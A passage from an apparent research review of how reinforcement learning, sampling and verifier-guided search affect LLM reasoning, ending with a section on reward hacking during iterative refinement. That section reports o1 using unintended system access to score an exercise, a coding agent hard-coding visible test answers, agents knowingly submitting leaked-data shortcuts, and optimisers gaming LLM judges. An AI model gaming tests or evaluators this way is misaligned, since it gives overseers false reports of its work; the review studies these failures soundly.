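In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an answer only if its reasoning was also correct. An 8-billion-parameter model graded the reasoning in each solution several times, and the researchers checked some of the grades by hand. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. The base model caught up when only final answers counted, but when the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every k up to 1,024. The gap was much smaller on two easier benchmarks,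 where the base model found sound solutions within a few tries, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They read the base model's right answers to 25 primary-school maths problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. They could do the same for only a few AIME problems. They also point out that a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by luck, and the base models overtook the trained ones in programming too. Guessing therefore explains some of the crossover in competition maths but probably not the one in code. (Even in code the evidence is mixed. Wen and colleagues cite another 2025 project, AceReason-Nemotron, whose trained model kept its lead on a programming benchmark at large k.)

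### Longer training and new combinations

Another reply is that the training runs were too short. As Wen and colleagues summarise it, *ProRL*, a 2025 paper on prolonged reinforcement learning, reported new patterns of reasoning but also some loss in pass@k. It attributed earlier negative results to training runs that used a single domain, such as maths, and stopped before the model had explored much. In Yue and colleagues' run, more training lowered pass@256, but they left open whether much larger-scale training would change the result.

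Controlled experiments show more directly what a model can learn. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model to predict what single functions do to a string of text, then used reinforcement learning on problems that chained functions together. The model learned combinations it had never seen, including chains longer than any in this training. Ordinary next-token training on the same data did not produce this result, and neither did reinforcement learning on single functions alone.

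That last result helps explain why other studies found so little improvement. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on separate maths skills mostly failed when a problem needed two of them together. *Composition-RL* (2026) instead trained models on chains of two maths problems. On chains of three, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 69%, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and a 30-billion-parameter model scored 78%, compared with 58%.

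In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts achieved nothing unless the model had already seen worked examples of two-part chains. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, suggests that this result depends on the state of the base model. In tests with three small models, some could carry out each individual step reliably but didn't improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training. After a modest amount of supervised practice at combining steps, they occasionally succeeded, and reinforcement learning could then build on those successes. So reinforcement learning can make a very rare combination common, but it needs some successes to start from.

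Some evidence also suggests a limit to what training can add. *OMEGA* and *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) both found that trained models had success rates near zero on problems that call for a qualitatively different method, although the models in *RL Grokking Recipe* reached 60–70% on some unseen combinations of programming skills.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, built a task in which they could check every step. A small model, trained from scratch, had to shrink a string to a single letter by applying replacement rules. For example, if "ae" may become "c" and "bc" may become "a", then "bae" shrinks to "a" in two steps. Each answer was limited to 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time.

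With 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems and none at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts that merge several rules, such as turning "bae" directly into "a". Training only on successful answers worked less well because the model also learned the invalid steps in those answers. GRPO compares successes with failures, so it could discourage steps that were common in failures. Qwen3-4B, a larger pretrained model, improved similarly at simplifying logic circuits.

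This is good evidence against the view that training only reweights solutions the model could already sample in practice. But the small model learned a shorter method, and the base model's failures depend partly on the token limit. With a higher limit, the base model might have solved some of the same problems one rule at a time.

### When no sample earns a reward

Xu and colleagues also used their splicing search, which joins parts of different attempts, to produce training data. They trained small Llama models on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require an agent to combine facts from several documents. When they trained the 3-billion-parameter model with ordinary GRPO, 93% of the groups contained no rewarded answer.

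| Training method (3-billion-parameter model) | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 4.0% | 24.0% |
| GRPO with independent samples | 2.1% | 16.8% |
| GRPO with a standard tree search | 4.3% | 18.4% |
| GRPO with the splicing search | 9.1% | 30.4% |

Bamboogle is a set of two-step questions from a different source. Ordinary GRPO made the model worse, and the agent learned to look things up about half as often. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern on MuSiQue, where its score fell from 6.6% to 5.6% with ordinary GRPO and rose to 10.7% with the splicing search.

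Each training step with the splicing search took 4.8 times as long as one with ordinary GRPO. The tree search took even longer and barely helped, so Xu and colleagues argue that extra computation alone can't explain the gain. These figures show that search can find successful outputs to train on when independent sampling finds almost none, but they are for single attempts, so they leave open whether the base model could have found the same answers with many samples.

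### Sharpening without training

If reinforcement learning only concentrates probability on answers the base model already favours, a developer should be able to get the same benefit without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by sampling each answer with a probability proportional to

P(answer | prompt)^α.

Sharpening raises each answer's probability to the power α and renormalizes. With α = 4, the value used in the paper, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Sharpening needs no evaluator because it relies on the base model giving better answers higher probability.

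Lowering the sampling temperature sharpens the choice of each token separately, which can have a different effect from sharpening complete answers. Suppose one opening leads to a single answer with 40% probability, and another leads to three answers with 20% probability each. With α = 2, sharpening each choice lowers the first opening's probability from 40% to 31%, because the second opening is more likely overall. Sharpening complete answers raises it to 57%, because the single most likely answer starts with that opening.

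Nobody can compute the sharpened probabilities of all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate them. The model writes a block of 192 tokens, then the software picks a random earlier point and has the model rewrite everything after it. The software accepts or rejects the new version using a formula that favours text to which the base model assigns a higher probability. After ten attempts, it moves on to the next block.

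For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the share of right answers was as follows.

| Benchmark | Base model | Low temperature | Sharpened answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (maths) | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| GPQA (science) | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |

The sharpened model nearly matched the GRPO-trained model on maths and beat it on programming, which the GRPO training hadn't covered. Its pass@k on MATH500 was also higher than the trained model's for every k above one. However, sharpening generated almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, and lowering the temperature alone achieved two thirds of GRPO's gain on MATH500.

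The result hasn't held up on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on AIME problems, where it was no better overall than always choosing the most likely token. With this method, more of Qwen3-4B's answers got stuck in repetition or never reached a conclusion. On MATH500, across three models, the method achieved only 18–27% of the gain from training, though the baseline there already used a reduced temperature.

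The base model then wrote the answers, but the trained model's token was used wherever the two disagreed about the most likely next one, which was only about 4% of tokens. On 120 AIME problems, the base 4-billion-parameter model was right 10.0% of the time, the trained model 19.3% and the mixture 18.4%. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, raised its accuracy to 13.2%.

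With 256 attempts per problem, the base and trained models solved nearly the same share of problems, 61.6% and 61.4%, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The mixture solved 67.5%, although its lead over the base model is within the margin of error. This result suggests that the trained model's own pass@k understates the value of its choices, but Zhang and colleagues say it doesn't prove that training created paths the base model lacked.

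### What carries over to search

Pass@k is based on complete, independent answers, so a low value doesn't limit what a stepwise search can find. In the earlier example of a program with ten functions, pass@1,024 is about one in 10 million, but a search that tests each function separately needs only 500 short drafts. Even if Yue and colleagues are right about training, their result doesn't show that search without training is limited to answers the base model would find in a few hundred independent attempts.

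The experiments on combining skills don't prove the opposite either, because the models' weights changed. They show that a model can produce the parts of a solution even when it almost never produces the whole. Stepwise search should help most in that situation, but it still needs a way to identify good parts.

Zhang and colleagues' results show how hard that can be. Where the two models disagreed, using the base model's most likely token gave less than a third of the benefit of using the trained model's. Fixed rules did worse. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write it at set places cut accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. Training had taught the model which token to choose at these points, whereas a search without training has to rely on its evaluator to make that choice.

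## How do errors in judging partial progress limit sequential search?

The exponential advantage of stepwise selection depends on exact scores for unfinished work. Exact scores are rare, and the errors in inexact ones can add up because a long search uses scores at every step.

### What an unfinished answer is worth

A sequential search has to choose each step before there is a finished result to test. *ToolPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark for evaluators of agents that use software tools, argues that search over long tasks depends on accurate scores for individual steps, because rewards given only at the end are often too sparse to guide it.

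The ideal score for an unfinished output is the average final result if the base policy wrote the rest. For a program that either passes or fails its tests, this is the chance that the base policy would complete it successfully. Suppose the program that merges meetings can begin in two equally likely ways, and the base policy would complete the first successfully 1.5% of the time and the second 0.5% of the time. A developer who picks beginnings in proportion to base probability times score will pick the first one 75% of the time. Of all the passing programs the base policy writes, 75% also begin that way, so this method of choosing introduces no bias.

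The same rule works for any number of steps. Let V₀ be the score before the first step, V₁ the score after it, and so on. The ideal score before a step is the average of the possible scores after it, so the rule multiplies each step's base probability by the score after it divided by the score before it. Over H steps, the intermediate scores cancel:

P(output) × (V₁/V₀) × (V₂/V₁) × … × (V_H/V_{H−1}) = P(output) × V_H/V₀

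V_H is the actual final result, so the procedure reproduces the base policy's own outputs, reweighted by how well they turned out.

Developers usually have to estimate these scores. They have the base policy write many complete outputs, record the results, and train a second model to predict the result from a partial output. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, sampled 50 to 100 solutions per training problem for this purpose. Estimating a low chance of success accurately takes far more samples. If a half-written program has a 1% chance of success, it takes about 10,000 completions to estimate that chance to within a tenth of its value.

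*GPRM* (2026) instead has the model write eight candidates through to the end at each step of the search before the evaluator scores that step. A 20-step answer could therefore require writing about 1,700 steps, compared with 160 for best-of-8.

Another common kind of evaluator, called a process reward model, predicts whether each step is correct. A correct step may not lead to success, since a true equation can be useless for solving the problem.

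### How small errors build up

Rohatgi and colleagues show how a small error can accumulate in their example of random strings of a, b and c that must avoid c. Suppose the scores are exact except for being 10% too high whenever the latest letter is a. Choosing letter by letter then produces an a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. In a string of 100 letters, this adds about two a's, which is hard to notice because the number of a's typically varies by about five either way by chance. In 10,000 letters, it adds about 238, much more than the random variation of about 50.

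For a small error ε, the surplus of a's is about εH/4, and random variation is about √H/2. Their ratio is ε√H/2, so the total error is of order ε√H. This error is commonly measured as the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under two distributions. Here it is about 0.19 for 100 letters and 0.98 for 10,000.

Every string still avoids c, which is enough for a developer who just wants a valid string, but the output has shifted in a way that nobody chose.

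The drift happens because the extra 10% stops the intermediate scores from cancelling. Each new "a" gets the bonus again, and no later step removes it. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors do not build up in this way if the wrong scores are still the exact scores for some other goal. Scores that a model learns from sampled results may not be consistent in this way.

In their other example, the score arrives one step late. The base policy writes random bits, while under the target each bit should be a 1 with probability 73%. For each partial string, the evaluator returns the ideal score of the string without its last bit, which is always within a factor of two of the right score. But both candidates for the next bit get the same score, so the search chooses between them at random, and only half the bits are ones, as under the base policy. Something similar can happen in programming when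 a badly designed function looks fine until another function has to use it.

### A search that can erase its steps

The late score still shows whether the previous choice was good. Rohatgi and colleagues use that information in an algorithm called VGB, which can erase steps as well as add them. It starts with an empty text and repeats the following moves:

1. With probability one half, it leaves the text unchanged. (This technical device ensures that the process settles into a stable distribution.)
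2. Otherwise, it gives each possible change a weight. The weight for erasing the last step is the current text's score. The weight for adding a new step is that step's base probability times the score of the longer text.
3. It makes one of these changes at random, in proportion to the weights.

With the late score, 65% of VGB's changes erase the last bit when it is a 0, compared with 41% when it is a 1. VGB therefore removes the bad bits, the 0s, more often, even though it cannot determine which bit to add.

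VGB also corrects the drift towards the letter a. In the long run, it moves from any text to a one-step extension as often as it moves back. VGB can change a finished output only by erasing its last step, so the share of time it spends at that output depends only on the output's base probability and its own score. If the developer can score finished outputs exactly, for example by running tests, errors in the intermediate scores slow the search but do not bias its results.

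The main guarantee holds when every intermediate score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the ideal. For a text built in H steps, about H² × (1 + ε)⁴ moves, up to logarithmic factors, then bring the finished outputs close to the target distribution. The algorithm may stop at an unfinished text and have to start again, which raises the total to about H³, although a small modification brings it back to H². For 100 steps, H² is 10,000 moves, compared with 100 for a search that never goes back. This is still a tiny fraction of the number of complete strings that an independent sampler would have to draw.

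The assumption is demanding, because a single promising text with a score near zero violates it. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that a small average error on the base policy's own outputs is not enough for any efficient algorithm to succeed. If nobody can score finished outputs exactly, VGB has a weaker guarantee. When the scores are accurate on average over the target's outputs, VGB gives most of those outputs a probability not too far below the target's.

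The experiments were small. On the letter task with learned scores, VGB stayed closer to the target than a search that only moved forward, and its advantage grew with length. Rohatgi and colleagues also tested a small model trained on strings of balanced brackets, 80% of them square, by giving it an unfamiliar beginning of 16 round brackets. No setting of either blockwise method they compared with VGB beat it on both accuracy and variety.

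In another experiment, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote tests for a Python function. Among successful outputs, VGB matched the target's distribution of lengths better, with an error of 69.8 compared with 92.2, but the types of data the tests used showed no clear difference. Most of these benefits required extra computation. To save time, the experiments stopped at the first finished output, which can bias the results.

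*Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extends the idea to generating images and planning the movements of several robots. Its backtracking search kept improving with more computation after one-directional guidance had levelled off.

### When repeated sampling overtakes search

Most searches guided by learned scores never return to a partial solution they have discarded. Yu, Li and Wang tested one such method, beam search, on problems from GSM8K and the harder MATH500, using two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath. Their version keeps several partial solutions, generates eight candidates from each at every step, and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

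A problem counted as solved if at least one of the finished solutions was right. With a single finished solution, search guided by a process reward model solved over 20 percentage points more of GSM8K than ordinary sampling. It was behind with 16 solutions and trailed by about five points with 32. On MATH500, search guided by predicted success was already behind ordinary sampling with four solutions, and trailed by about 20 points with 32.

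The table shows how the gap depended on difficulty for DeepSeekMath. Positive numbers mean that search solved more problems, in percentage points.

| MATH500 problems | Predicted success, 1 solution | Predicted success, 32 solutions | Step correctness, 1 solution | Step correctness, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
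| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, with no training on that level | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The comparison counts finished solutions, and the result would look worse for search if it counted computation. The search generated eight candidates for every path it kept, so finishing 32 solutions took roughly as much text as 256 independent attempts.

Searches failed mainly because the evaluator discarded every path that could still have led to a right answer. Yu, Li and Wang tested whether a path was still valid by having the model complete it 4 or 16 times and checking whether any completion was right. In 77–89% of the failed searches guided by predicted success, at least one valid path was available at every step, but at some step the search kept none of them. The evaluator made this mistake most often when few candidates were valid, and so on the problems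 where search should have helped most.

Suppose an independent attempt succeeds 10% of the time, while a search has a 95% chance of keeping a valid path at each of 20 steps. The search succeeds 36% of the time, which is much better than one attempt. But at least one of 32 independent attempts succeeds 97% of the time. To match that, a wider search would need a 99.8% chance of keeping a valid path at each step.

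The search kept a valid path more often when it relied less on the scores. Choosing candidates at random, with better odds for higher scores, raised that rate by 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points, depending on the setting. Judging each candidate by one sampled completion gave smaller gains. Yu, Li and Wang measured these effects on single selection steps. They did not test larger evaluators, or whether the gains were enough for a complete search to catch up with repeated sampling.

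Newer evaluators still have both faults. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that language models that write out their reasoning as they check a solution step by step sometimes accept wrong steps and sometimes reject right ones. Making the models uniformly stricter by changing their internal activations caught more errors but also led them to reject more correct solutions. Adjusting strictness separately for each solution reduced this problem. Zhou and colleagues also cite evidence that specialised evaluators become outdated quickly, with general-purpose Qwen3 models outperforming a much larger evaluator built for the task.

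### Stalling and going confidently wrong

Bad scores can stall a search or steer it toward bad outputs. A search stalls when its scores distinguish better candidates from worse ones too poorly. With the late score, for example, extra candidates use more compute but the output remains the same as the base policy's. If the scores consistently favour some kind of bad output, each selection moves the search further toward it, and the rising score looks like progress. This can happen even if the model does not try to fool its evaluator.

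The losses that Yu, Li and Wang measured could come from either problem. Even an evaluator that chose at random would reduce the number of problems solved, because the surviving solutions share early steps and so vary less than independent attempts. Accuracy below that of a single attempt would be a clearer sign that the evaluator favors wrong partial solutions.

In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) looked for this with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 5,975 questions in ten subjects. They ran the same beam search with two evaluators: a process reward model and the language model's own perplexity, which favours predictable text. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly by a single attempt and by a search that kept four paths.

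| Model | Perplexity: single attempt | Perplexity: four paths | Process reward model: single attempt | Process reward model: four paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

With perplexity as the evaluator, search stopped improving Qwen's scores and seems to have lowered those of the other two models, though standard errors of up to 3.4 points make those losses uncertain. The better evaluator helped all three models. The largest width tested was four, so scores could still decline at the larger widths where Yu, Li and Wang saw this happen.

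Dalal and colleagues explain the losses with a simple model. One candidate is right and the other n − 1 are wrong. The right one is better by Δ, and each score contains random noise of typical size σ. With many wrong candidates, one of them will probably get a lucky score, about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)) above its true quality. The paper therefore predicts that search helps up to about

n = 1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²))

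candidates. If Δ equals σ, that is fewer than three; if Δ is three times σ, it is about 91. A modest improvement in the evaluator can therefore be worth more than a much wider search.

A real drop in accuracy below that of a single attempt, however, would need a systematic error, such as scoring fluent but wrong steps too highly. Random noise alone wouldn't cause it in this model, because the right candidate has the higher average score, so picking the highest score is always at least as good as picking at random. In 25 cases where a single attempt was right and the search was wrong, the wrong answer consistently had the higher score. This is only weak evidence of a systematic error, since a search for high scores tends to end with high scores whether or not its answer is right.

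A stalled search mostly returns outputs the base policy might have produced anyway, but a search misled by an evaluator's confident errors can move far from the base policy, toward whatever outputs the evaluator overrates.

### A precedent from offline reinforcement learning

A similar problem arises in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy from a fixed record of past actions and cannot try anything new. The usual method alternates between estimating how much reward each action leads to under the current policy and using those estimates to improve the policy. Every round of estimates comes from the same data.

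*Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) found that stopping after one round of improvement often worked better than continuing on benchmark tasks with simulated robots. On data from a moderately skilled running robot, one round scored 55.6, several full rounds scored 40.8, and continuous small updates scored 47.4. *You Only Evaluate Once* (Goo and Niekum, 2021) also found that a method with a single round of value estimation was competitive on some of these tasks.

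Brandfonbrener and colleagues identified two causes. First, as the policy moves away from the recorded behaviour, less of the data applies to it, so the estimates become less accurate. Second, the method picks actions whose value it has overestimated, and the next round of estimates, based on the same data, repeats the mistake and spreads it to earlier actions. Separate estimators trained on fresh data did not show the same overestimation, although their errors still grew as the policy moved away from the data.

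More rounds sometimes work better than one. On data from a robot that moved at random, the best earlier iterative method scored 35.4, while no one-round method scored above 7. Random behaviour covers many situations, which makes the estimates more reliable, and it leaves a lot of room for improvement. Adding surprisingly little data from a better robot put the one-round method ahead again.

In one version of the one-round method, the program still selects throughout the run, considering several actions at every step and taking the one with the highest estimated value. These results therefore don't show that one selection is better than many. The method doesn't estimate values again for each new policy. Its scores, like the ideal score for unfinished text, describe what happens if the original policy continues. The risk for language models is in searches that reuse a fixed evaluator, because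 later rounds can build on its mistakes instead of correcting them.

### Proofs with parts that a computer can check

In formal mathematics, a computer can check each completed part exactly. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number above 2. Dozens of Claude agents wrote the proof in 11 days using Lean, a programming language for proofs. They followed a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof, so the advance was in checking the argument rather than finding a new one.

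The agents used Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a lab at Columbia University, describes as a tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. The platform checked each proof an agent submitted, assuming that the statements the proof relied on were true. Once those statements were also proved, the agents could build on the result without worrying about hidden errors. The final proof uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. If each had carried even a 1 in 10,000 risk of an undetected error, the chance that the complete proof was sound would have been only about 5%.

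Even with exact checking, the agents in the first attempts lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, which kept a map of what remained to be proved.

A proof checker also can't determine whether an unproved statement is true. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, other agents usually reviewed statements before anyone tried to prove them, and caught several false ones. One false lemma passed review, but another agent found a counterexample before anyone wrote a proof that relied on the lemma.

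Because Prove2Me checked the parts separately, Anthropic rechecked the whole proof at the end and used two independent checkers. Proof checkers can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates a flaw, since patched, that made Lean accept a false proof.

Lean gave the agents no estimate of how close an open statement was to being proved, although such an estimate would be closer to the ideal score. The agents had to judge this themselves, and they were often wrong. They expected one step to take weeks, but an agent finished it in two hours and 16 minutes, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part. They estimated that another lemma would take a few days, although its proof needed a theorem that they expected to take months.

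## When does repeated refinement raise the score without improving the work?

An evaluator's mistakes can mislead a search by accident, but a model that sees its scores can also start to exploit those mistakes. If an attempt scores well because the evaluator overrates it, the next attempt can repeat whatever earned the points. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking because it happens through the prompt, without any training. Huang and colleagues showed that best-of-n also favours overrated outputs. However, its candidates are independent, so a flaw that raises one candidate's score doesn't influence the others.

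The idea goes back to two papers from 2024. In one, *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Alexander Pan, Jones and colleagues had a model repeatedly rewrite tweets to get more engagement. In tests with simulated people, engagement rose, but the tweets became more toxic. The score measured engagement correctly but didn't account for toxicity.

That loop refines an output. The same paper also considers loops that refine a course of action, where an agent meets an obstacle and looks for another way to its goal. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) cites a case from OpenAI's tests of its o1 model. A security exercise couldn't be completed as intended because its software was misconfigured. The model found that it could reach the system running the exercise and used that access to get a high score without solving the problem. Here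 a failure, rather than a score, led the model to the unintended route.

### Essays that mainly pleased their judge

The other paper, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), tested whether a score can stop tracking what it is supposed to measure. It started with 23 personal essays written for college applications. One copy of a language model, the judge, scored each essay from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail and style, and suggested improvements. A second copy rewrote the essay, and the two continued for five rounds. Three people then graded each version by the same written criteria, and no grader saw more than one version from the same series of rewrites.

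With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human scores and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. Grammar was the only criterion on which both sets of scores kept rising. On the other criteria, the human scores stopped improving after one round or fell in the last few rounds.

Pan and colleagues also had the same model grade each version in a fresh conversation, without the earlier drafts and comments. Those scores stayed close to the human ones. So GPT-3.5 could grade these essays about as people did, but it graded too generously when it took part in the rewriting.

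The gap between the judge's scores and human scores also depended on how many earlier rounds the two copies saw. In different runs, the judge and the author each saw either one or three. The gap was clear when both saw the same number, and larger at three than at one. When the numbers differed, the gap was not statistically significant, though with only 23 essays per setting, the test may have missed a real gap. Pan and colleagues suggest that two copies of a model with the same history come to misread the criteria in the same way.

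GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and the scores humans gave it rose again in the later rounds. That suggests stronger models may be less prone to the problem, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

Grading each draft in a fresh conversation is a simple precaution, but it only helps with errors that come from the conversation. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on their own judgments of answers to primary-school maths problems. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families made the same mistakes, and a strict panel from three families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. This shows that a new judge can share the old one's flaws, although the training changed the weights and so isn't an example of in-context reward hacking.

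### Programs that pass only the visible tests

In programming, the evaluator is usually a set of tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a program that reads a common data format to a complete operating system. The agents saw a written specification and tests that checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests checked combinations of those features, which the specification also required. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables in one query and group rows in another, while a hidden test did both in the same query.

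The paper measures the gap between the share of visible tests and the share of hidden tests that a program passes. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a gap of 43 to 48 percentage points with each of three search methods. One method kept revising the latest program, another did the same but returned the best-scoring version, and the third branched out from the most promising programs. No method consistently produced the smallest gap. OpenAI's Codex had its largest gap when the search returned the best-scoring version, while the open-source agent OpenCode had its largest with branching.

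The largest gaps grew with the size of the program. The largest was 21 points on tasks with a reference solution of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000 lines. The gap at the 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

More search didn't reliably close the gap and often widened it. Codex and Claude Code started with smaller gaps, but these clearly grew in later steps. The typical gap stayed flatter with the method that returned the best-scoring version.

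In the most extreme case, an agent that was supposed to write a compiler instead stored the answers to the visible tests. Its program passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search kept the program with the stored answers because it scored higher. Best-of-n would have made the same choice between those two programs.

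### Gaming or lack of skill?

Zhao and colleagues call the difference between visible and hidden test scores the reward hacking gap, but an honest programmer with limited skill would have a gap too, because getting features to work together is harder than getting each one to work alone. Once a program passes every visible test, the gap is the share of hidden tests it fails. Weaker models had larger gaps despite nearly the same visible scores, as we would expect if the gap came from a lack of skill.

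The programs also suggest that most failures weren't deliberate. The researchers inspected them and rarely found exploits like the fake compiler. Far more often, an agent had built features that worked separately but not together. One database with this problem passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones.

The researchers also added combinations of features to the visible tests. On one database task, this cut the gap from 35 points to 9, so the agent could do the work but had lacked the feedback. But on the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed.

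In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler under continuous human supervision. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all of its failures came from accepting invalid programs. Its developers had used a well-known test suite that contained only valid programs, so the feedback did not reveal the problem.

The work can improve even as the gap between visible and hidden test scores grows. Suppose a program passes 50% of the visible tests and 30% of the hidden ones, and after more search it passes 100% and 60%. The gap has doubled, but so has the share of hidden tests the program passes.

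An earlier experiment, in an appendix to Zhao and colleagues' paper, avoids this difficulty by measuring whether the real result improved at all. Three models had 100 steps to speed up small pieces of code for graphics processors. The visible score was the speed of each piece on its own, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. The share of tasks where only the visible score improved rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

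This is the most direct evidence in the paper that longer refinement can raise a score without improving the work. But it doesn't show how much of the rise came from gaming, because even a real improvement to code that takes up 1% of the training time would barely affect the total.

In the same experiment, the researchers had the model review its own history for signs of reward hacking whenever it reached a new best score. Across the three models, this lowered the share of tasks with only a visible gain from 78.5% to 59.1%. On a second set of tasks, which included scheduling and packing problems, that share rose from 44.1% to 64.8% with the same reviews.

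### Shortcuts that agents could have ignored

Lack of skill is a less convincing explanation for taking a shortcut when an agent recognises the shortcut and can do the task honestly. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) built three prediction tasks from artificial tables of data. Two contained a real pattern to learn and a shortcut that worked only because the public test data overlapped with the training data. In the third, the labels were random, so an honest agent could only report that there was nothing to learn. Agents repeatedly edited a prediction program and kept the changes that raised its public score. *BAITBENCH* then scored the finished program on separate hidden data.

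Two language models checked each finished program for reward hacking and flagged 57.1% of runs across seven agents. The rates were 82.5% and 72.5% on the two tasks with a real pattern, but only 16.3% on the task with random labels. Adding a rule against such shortcuts to the instructions reduced the overall rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24 percentage points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by eight.

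Another language model then looked for signs that the agent was aware of the shortcut in the runs that both judges had called reward hacking. For six of the seven agents, it found them in at least 88% of those runs. But an agent could know about a shortcut without considering it illegitimate. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of these runs and questioned its validity in only 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7%, yet still submitted the result.

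These rates are for finished runs, so they don't show how much the repeated feedback contributed. An agent might have used the same shortcut on its first attempt.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, swapped the expected answers of two visible tests in each of 184 programming problems, so that correct programs failed both. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then revised their programs up to eight times in response to feedback. The share of correct programs, judged by the intact hidden tests, fell over the rounds for all six models. For most, the largest drop came after the first piece of feedback.

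Most models rarely wrote special code to pass the incorrect tests. More often, they treated the tests as correct and their reading of the problem as mistaken, then changed the program to solve a different problem. This raised the visible score but made the program worse. It is closer to misplaced trust than to cheating, since a careful programmer might also believe the tests.

Training can make models more or less willing to follow wrong feedback. When Chen and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3 8B with reinforcement learning on ordinary feedback, the number of revisions they classed as reward hacking rose from 229 to 855. When they added examples with wrong feedback to the training data, the number fell to 85. The resulting model did slightly worse on another programming benchmark, perhaps because it had also become less willing to follow correct feedback.

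An evolutionary search keeps whatever scores well, so it can exploit a flaw in its evaluator even if no model in the search has identified that flaw. Georgiev and colleagues observed a "cheating phenomenon" when they used AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems. Some evaluators only approximated a condition, for example by checking whether a function was positive at a limited number of points. A search can then find a function that is positive at all those points but negative somewhere between them. AlphaEvolve also exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models used in some setups.

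*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes similar problems in commercial software that automatically rewrote instructions for agents reviewing contracts. In one case, an LLM judge compared an agent's explanations with those of a human reviewer. The software changed the instructions so that every explanation contained the judge's preferred terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding defects.

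In another case, the software was tuning a judge of code quality to agree better with people. It replaced the judge's scoring guide with a placeholder, and the judge stopped giving usable scores. The surrounding program treated each missing score as a 3 out of 5. Because 3 was closer to the average human score than the judge's real scores were, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the software selected the broken version. Wahi's account covers one engineer's own systems and mostly small test sets, so it shows how such failures happen but not how common they are.

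### When a cheat stays in the prompt

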